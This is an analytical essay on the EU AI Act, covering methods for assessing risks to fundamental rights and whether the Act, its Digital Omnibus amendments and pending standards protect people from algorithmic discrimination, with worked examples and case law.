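The newest reply to this scepticism comes from Gasiola and colleagues, two of whom work at the same institute of technology as Orwat. They think assessors can rank harms to rights without giving them a value in euros. Courts already do something like this when they decide that data protection outweighs a business interest, and over many cases their decisions reveal an order of seriousness. But a court that favours data protection in one case may favour the business in another, so the resulting order ranks situations rather than rights.

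Gasiola and colleagues also warn against simply multiplying probability by severity. On an invented scale, a catastrophe with a severity of 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance scores 0.001, while a nuisance with a severity of 1 and a one-in-a-hundred chance scores 0.01. An assessor who looked only at the scores would worry more about the nuisance. They therefore recommend judging severity before probability. They see this order in the Act, which bans most real-time facial recognition by police in public places because the interference is so severe, whatever the probability of harm in a given case.

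Their method becomes less convincing when they ask the assessor to weigh the expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose, the reduction in risk from regulation, and the cost of regulation. A ranking does not provide the quantities this requires. An assessor may know that discrimination is worse than delay, for example, without knowing how much delay would outweigh it.

Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that a company could easily exploit the choices involved in measuring risk, which they call "risk hacking". It could define probability per decision. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the risk sounds small, but over 100,000 decisions harm to somebody is almost certain. A company could also collect little data, observe no harm, and report the probability as zero. Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking for estimates under several definitions, and they accept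 that the choice of method is political. They show that some grading of rights is possible, but concede much of the complaint about hidden value judgements.

Like Ebers, Novelli and colleagues object that the Act sorts systems by broad areas of use. They propose assessing concrete scenarios instead, using a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The assessor considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, how people respond, and how these factors affect one another. For the lender, the hazard would be a wrong refusal. Exposure would depend on how many people apply, and vulnerability on whether they could borrow elsewhere. A response such as manual review might reduce the harm, or increase it if the reviewers are biased.

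A proportionality test follows, based on the work of the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. It compares how strongly the system affects the values at stake with how strongly the safeguards would restrict those values. If the burden is grossly disproportionate, the system is in the wrong risk category. Novelli and colleagues thought that companies could use the method to contest a high-risk label or to run their own risk management. The method would make assessments more specific, and it accounts for vulnerability, which an error rate does not. But somebody still has to judge how strong each effect is, and a company contesting its own label has an interest in the result.

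In *The AI Act* (2025), Mantelero objects to letting companies define the benefits that are supposed to justify a risk. He thinks developers can assess harms because they can use human rights law to identify them, but that no comparable framework exists for benefits, which might be purely economic. The Karlsruhe group would presumably dispute that developers can assess harms this way, since they think the law leaves open what counts as a harm.

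Mantelero's own model for rights impact assessments meets more of the objections than the others do. The assessor takes each right separately and grades four things as low, medium, high or very high:

- the probability of adverse consequences
- exposure, meaning how much of the potentially affected group they would reach
- the gravity of the harm to the right
- the effort needed to overcome and reverse it

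A four-by-four grid combines probability and exposure into likelihood, another combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into a level of risk for that right. He uses labels because numbers would suggest false precision, and four grades because people tend to choose the middle grade when the number is odd. He gives no total score. Any balancing against other rights comes afterwards, so an important competing interest may justify a high impact but cannot lower its rating.

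Measuring exposure within the affected group also corrects a fault in a model that the Alan Turing Institute drew up for the Council of Europe. That model counts people in fixed bands, starting with 1 to 10,000. A health system's software would therefore receive the lowest grade for reach even if it discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease.

Mantelero also wants assessors to ask, at both the start and the end, whether an alternative without AI would do the job with less risk. This answers the objection that relying on metrics means taking a system's use for granted. His grids do not determine which concept of fairness to apply, and they rely heavily on expert judgement. He reports positive feedback from workshops in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara, but this is not evidence that two teams would give the same system the same grades.

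### Assessments in practice

Article 27, one of the postponed high-risk duties, will require some deployers to carry out such assessments. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but the Act does not require them to publish the full assessment, which makes it hard for outsiders to challenge a grade.

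In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für Grundrechte und Demokratie*, a presentation in Vienna in March, Reichel (2026) gave some idea of what organisations want. Reichel, who heads the data and digital sector at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, quoted an official in a German public administration who asked for guidance that was "relatively practical" and not "halfway vague". Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, which may help, but Mantelero doubts that a questionnaire alone can capture how a system will affect people in a particular setting.

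Reichel also reported that interviewees often named efficiency as the most important, or even the only, purpose of using AI. The quotations are selected, so they do not show how common this attitude is. But his outline of a rights assessment ends with necessity and proportionality, and saving staff time is a weak reason for limiting a right. Mantelero gives the example of a city that tracks drivers in real time. Proving that the tracking makes traffic management cheaper would not reduce its effect on the drivers' privacy.

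## Whether the Act protects people from discrimination

EU law prohibited many forms of discrimination by employers and by sellers of goods and services long before the AI Act. The Act can add prevention, and help for people who try to enforce the older law after software has ranked or rejected them. Before the Commission published its first draft of the Act, Orwat had examined how badly people needed that help.

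### Forty-seven cases

Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency funded Orwat's 2019 study, *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*. Between February 2018 and July 2019 he reviewed the literature. He also questioned equality bodies (the public bodies that promote equal treatment in each EU country) and described 47 cases. Many are American, and some involve unequal treatment that was legal. Researchers and journalists found a large share of the cases in systems they could test from outside, such as advertising platforms and face recognition services. The collection therefore shows how discrimination can arise, but not how common it is.

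Discrimination often results from biased records. According to a media report, Amazon trained a recruitment tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Discrimination can also result when developers choose the wrong thing to predict. One commercial system for allocating extra medical care used patients' expected costs as a proxy for their health. Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill white patients, so they were less likely to be given the extra care.

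Discrimination can also arise when nobody has supplied biased data. Researchers placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries. Men saw it 20 per cent more often than women, although women were more likely to click on it. The researchers explained that advertisers pay more to reach women, so the advertisement lost more of the automated auctions to show ads to women.

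Deleting gender or ethnic origin from the data is a poor remedy for discrimination, because other details can act as proxies for them. For example, a postcode may reveal ethnic origin. Companies may also have little reason to look for discrimination, since a system can discriminate and still be accurate enough for their purposes.

Orwat thought that German law already prohibited such discrimination in employment and private contracts, whatever technology caused it, so he did not ask for a wider ban. He thought the weak point was enforcement. Victims had to sue individually, and the agency could neither sue nor demand documents. He proposed giving associations a right of collective action, requiring operators to document systems that were particularly prone to discriminate, and letting the agency see these records when it suspected a breach. He also wanted the agency to test systems even when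 it had no such suspicion, and public authorities to consult it before buying or using such software.

### Why victims struggle to prove their case

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as gender, age, disability or ethnic origin. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), a legal analysis of the Act, points out that direct discrimination does not require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. For example, an employer that marks applicants down for having worked part-time will reject more women, because more women work part-time. Such a rule is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, and saving money is not a sufficient aim by itself.

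German law makes discrimination somewhat easier to prove. A claimant must show that someone else was treated better, that the two of them differ in a protected characteristic, and that this characteristic was probably the cause. The defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate.

Algorithms make even this initial evidence hard to produce. In a Danish case, companies showed job advertisements on Facebook only to men. Women could not complain about advertisements they had never seen, and the Danish equality body could act only because people who had seen them came forward. An applicant who knows she was rejected would need other applicants' results and some statistical skill to detect a pattern of discrimination, especially if the tool relied on a proxy.

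Orwat found that outsiders can sometimes expose such patterns without seeing the algorithm, by sending a website thousands of test requests. This method does not work for closed procedures, or for offers that a company shows to only one person. The secrecy can also hurt employers, because once a court suspects discrimination, an employer that cannot explain its software will struggle to show that using it was justified.

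### Certified and still unlawful

Courts usually examine discrimination after it has happened. They ask whether a particular difference in treatment was justified, given its purpose, its setting and the alternatives. Under the Act, a provider certifies a system before selling it and accepts some residual risk. Orwat and colleagues warn that a certified system may therefore discriminate against some percentage of people.

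Suppose a recruitment tool assesses 10 million suitable applicants, of whom 1 million belong to an ethnic minority.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Wrongly rejected | 90,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 3% | 1.2% |

A provider that had set a 2 per cent limit on its overall error rate would pass its own test, even though minority applicants are three times as likely as majority applicants to be wrongly rejected. At the majority's rate, 20,000 of the minority's 30,000 wrongful rejections would not have happened.

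The employer's lawyer could use the same figures to say that the tool accepts 97 per cent of suitable minority applicants and 99 per cent of the others, which sounds like a small gap. Despite the CE mark, a court would still have to decide whether the gap amounts to a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether using the tool was necessary. Necessity would be hard to argue if the provider could have corrected the gap with better training data, or if a recruiter could have rechecked the rejections at reasonable cost.

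Certification is still useful. Discrimination law offers little to the 90,000 majority applicants, because no protected characteristic explains why the tool rejected them, but the Act's requirements on accuracy and testing also apply to their cases. The danger is that employers will mistake the mark for proof that they may lawfully use the tool on anyone.

### Treating people as individuals

Suppose the provider then improves the tool until both groups have an error rate of 1 per cent. Orwat (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* that equal error rates do not remove every objection. He draws on the German Federal Constitutional Court's "object formula", under which the state violates human dignity if it treats a person as a mere object. The court has since added that nobody may treat people in a way that denies the value they have for their own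 sake.

Orwat considers statistical discrimination a threat to dignity. It means judging a person by the average traits of a group because examining the individual costs more. In a Belgian case under investigation in 2019, an energy company refused to supply people in one postcode area, including those who could easily pay, because many residents had poor payment habits. A machine learning model uses many variables instead of a single postcode and may predict much better, but it still assigns each person to a category, often one built entirely from other people's data.

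A group-fair tool can therefore be unjust to someone whose life does not fit the pattern. It might, for instance, give a woman who left school at 16 and later taught herself accounting the low score typical of early school leavers. Orwat cites the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who thinks that treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to available and relevant evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. Orwat acknowledges the dilemma that, to know every applicant this well, a company would have to collect far more personal data. He concludes that the people concerned should control the data, and that human decision-makers may have to gather some of the information.

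A Finnish credit case gives the argument some legal support. In 2018, according to Orwat, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, a lender that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. Its scoring system used gender, mother tongue, age and place of residence. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. The applicant had no record of default and would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The company replied that individual checks did not suit a fast, automated service. The tribunal prohibited the procedure and backed the ban with a fine of €100,000.

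The tribunal objected both to the use of protected characteristics and to the lack of any individual assessment. It held that assumptions drawn from other people's data were not acceptable reasons to refuse a loan, particularly if the applicant had no chance to explain his finances. Because both faults were present, the ruling does not establish that a score without protected characteristics would be unlawful, though many such scores would still rely on other people's data.

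Human decision-makers generalise as well. A recruiter who prefers graduates relies on what she knows about other graduates, and even in an interview she compares the answers with those of earlier candidates. If judging people by experience with others violated their dignity, hardly any selection procedure could be lawful. Orwat and colleagues admit that people also treat one another as numbers, but they point out that a fully automated decision usually leaves no room for further information about the person. A tool that many employers use can also do wider harm than a prejudiced recruiter, who affects only the applicants she sees, because it can lead all those employers to reject the same person.

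Orwat reports that the legal scholars Martini and Nink see dignity at stake when an automated decision harms people who have no adequate way to contest it. In their view, analysing personal data with an algorithm does not by itself turn anyone into an object. They think people affected should be told that the decision was automated, receive the main reasons on request, and be able to give their side and obtain a review.

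This test is more workable than a general objection to statistics, and the Finnish tribunal's remark about the applicant's lack of a hearing fits it well. Orwat's reply is mainly practical. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, but with wide exceptions, and people must discover such a decision before they can challenge it. Many may find the effort too great. The AI Act makes a challenge easier by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but not a right to a fresh decision. Its rules on human oversight also don't require the overseer to consider each applicant's circumstances.

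The constitutional argument also applies more strongly to some users of AI than to others. The object formula originally restrained the state. In 2019, the German court held that fundamental rights can bind a private company almost or even just as strictly as they bind the state, if the company is as dominant as the state. That might cover a major online platform, but hardly a small firm with many competitors.

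### What the Act adds to discrimination law

The strongest argument for the Act is that it can help produce evidence of discrimination. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Providers must also document the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. Under Article 77, as adopted in 2024, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request this documentation when they need it for their work. If the documentation is insufficient, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

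This is close to what Orwat proposed in 2019. In the recruitment example, an equality body could obtain the two error rates that no rejected applicant could have calculated. It could then support a claim, or warn employers before anyone sued. But applicants have no right to the file, and a provider that measured only the overall rate could hand over only the 1.2 per cent figure.

The Digital Omnibus may also have made this access harder. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights and human rights organisations, lists Article 77 among the safeguards that the amendments weakened or complicated. It also reports that providers who exempt their own systems from the high-risk duties no longer have to publish their reasons in the EU database. This will make it harder for equality bodies and journalists to spot doubtful exemptions.

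Meding sees a gap in the Act's duties on bias. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system, whereas most fairness metrics measure the system's results. Article 15 deals with biased results directly only for systems that keep learning after release and might learn from their own errors. So a provider could check that its training data include enough minority applicants and still sell a tool that wrongly rejects 3 per cent of them.

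Article 9 gives some protection against discrimination. It requires providers to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination, so a provider could not ignore a known difference in error rates between groups. But the provider would decide for itself whether the remaining difference was acceptable. Meding adds that providers may not know how customers will use a system. Results from testing a system on one employer's applicants may be a poor guide to how it performs on another's.

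He therefore regards the two bodies of law as complements. The Act sets requirements for products, and discrimination law protects the people those products affect. Courts have not yet settled how the two laws interact. Meding suggests that the Act, as the more specific law, could take precedence on the matters it covers, while discrimination law would still govern results that the Act leaves unregulated. A company would have difficulty using this precedence as a defence against discrimination claims, because the Act's Recital 9 states that people keep their existing rights and remedies under EU law.

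### Permission to look for bias

A company that wants to compare error rates by ethnic origin needs to know or estimate people's ethnic origin. EU data protection law prohibits processing such sensitive data, which also include data on health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems an exception for detecting and correcting bias.

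The Commission proposed extending it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU summary. The legal news site Mondaq reports that EU data protection authorities supported the aim of solving practical problems with the Act but warned against weakening protection of personal data.

The final version, Article 4a, extends the exception beyond providers of high-risk systems, but with strict conditions, which the law firm DLA Piper lists in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Processing sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The company must secure the sensitive data, restrict access to them, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Companies outside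 the original exception may use sensitive data only to address biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

Article 4a creates no general duty to look for bias. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) had criticised the proposal for making sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users of AI. EDRi adds that regulators will find misuse harder to detect outside the high-risk tier, where most of the Act's requirements do not apply. It also doubts that replacing names with codes gives enough protection, because AI tools can re-identify people in such datasets.

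Orwat's 2019 study supports part of the case for the change, since he noted that finding discrimination may require sensitive data. But permission is a weak incentive to test, because a company outside the high-risk tier may produce evidence against itself by testing and has nothing to disclose if it doesn't. The duty to delete the data protects the people in the dataset, but an equality body that investigates years later may be unable to repeat the test and have to trust the company's records.

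### The missing standard on bias

The details of bias testing depend largely on a European standard that is still being prepared. In July 2026, DLA Piper listed data governance among the subjects still awaiting harmonised standards. Until a standard on bias takes effect, providers have to choose their own methods and are not presumed to have met the law.

A finished standard could make tests more comparable, for example by requiring providers to report errors separately for each group. But Meding doubts that standards bodies can go much further than the Act. If Article 10 concerns only the data that go into a system, a standard may not be able to require tests of its outputs. He warns that following the standard could then create a false sense of safety. The presumption of conformity would cover only the AI Act's requirements, so an employer could not rely on it in a discrimination claim.

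The postponement of the high-risk duties also leaves a lasting gap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that systems in the listed areas already on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private employer could keep using an older, unmodified recruitment tool after that date, even if its provider had never checked the data for bias.
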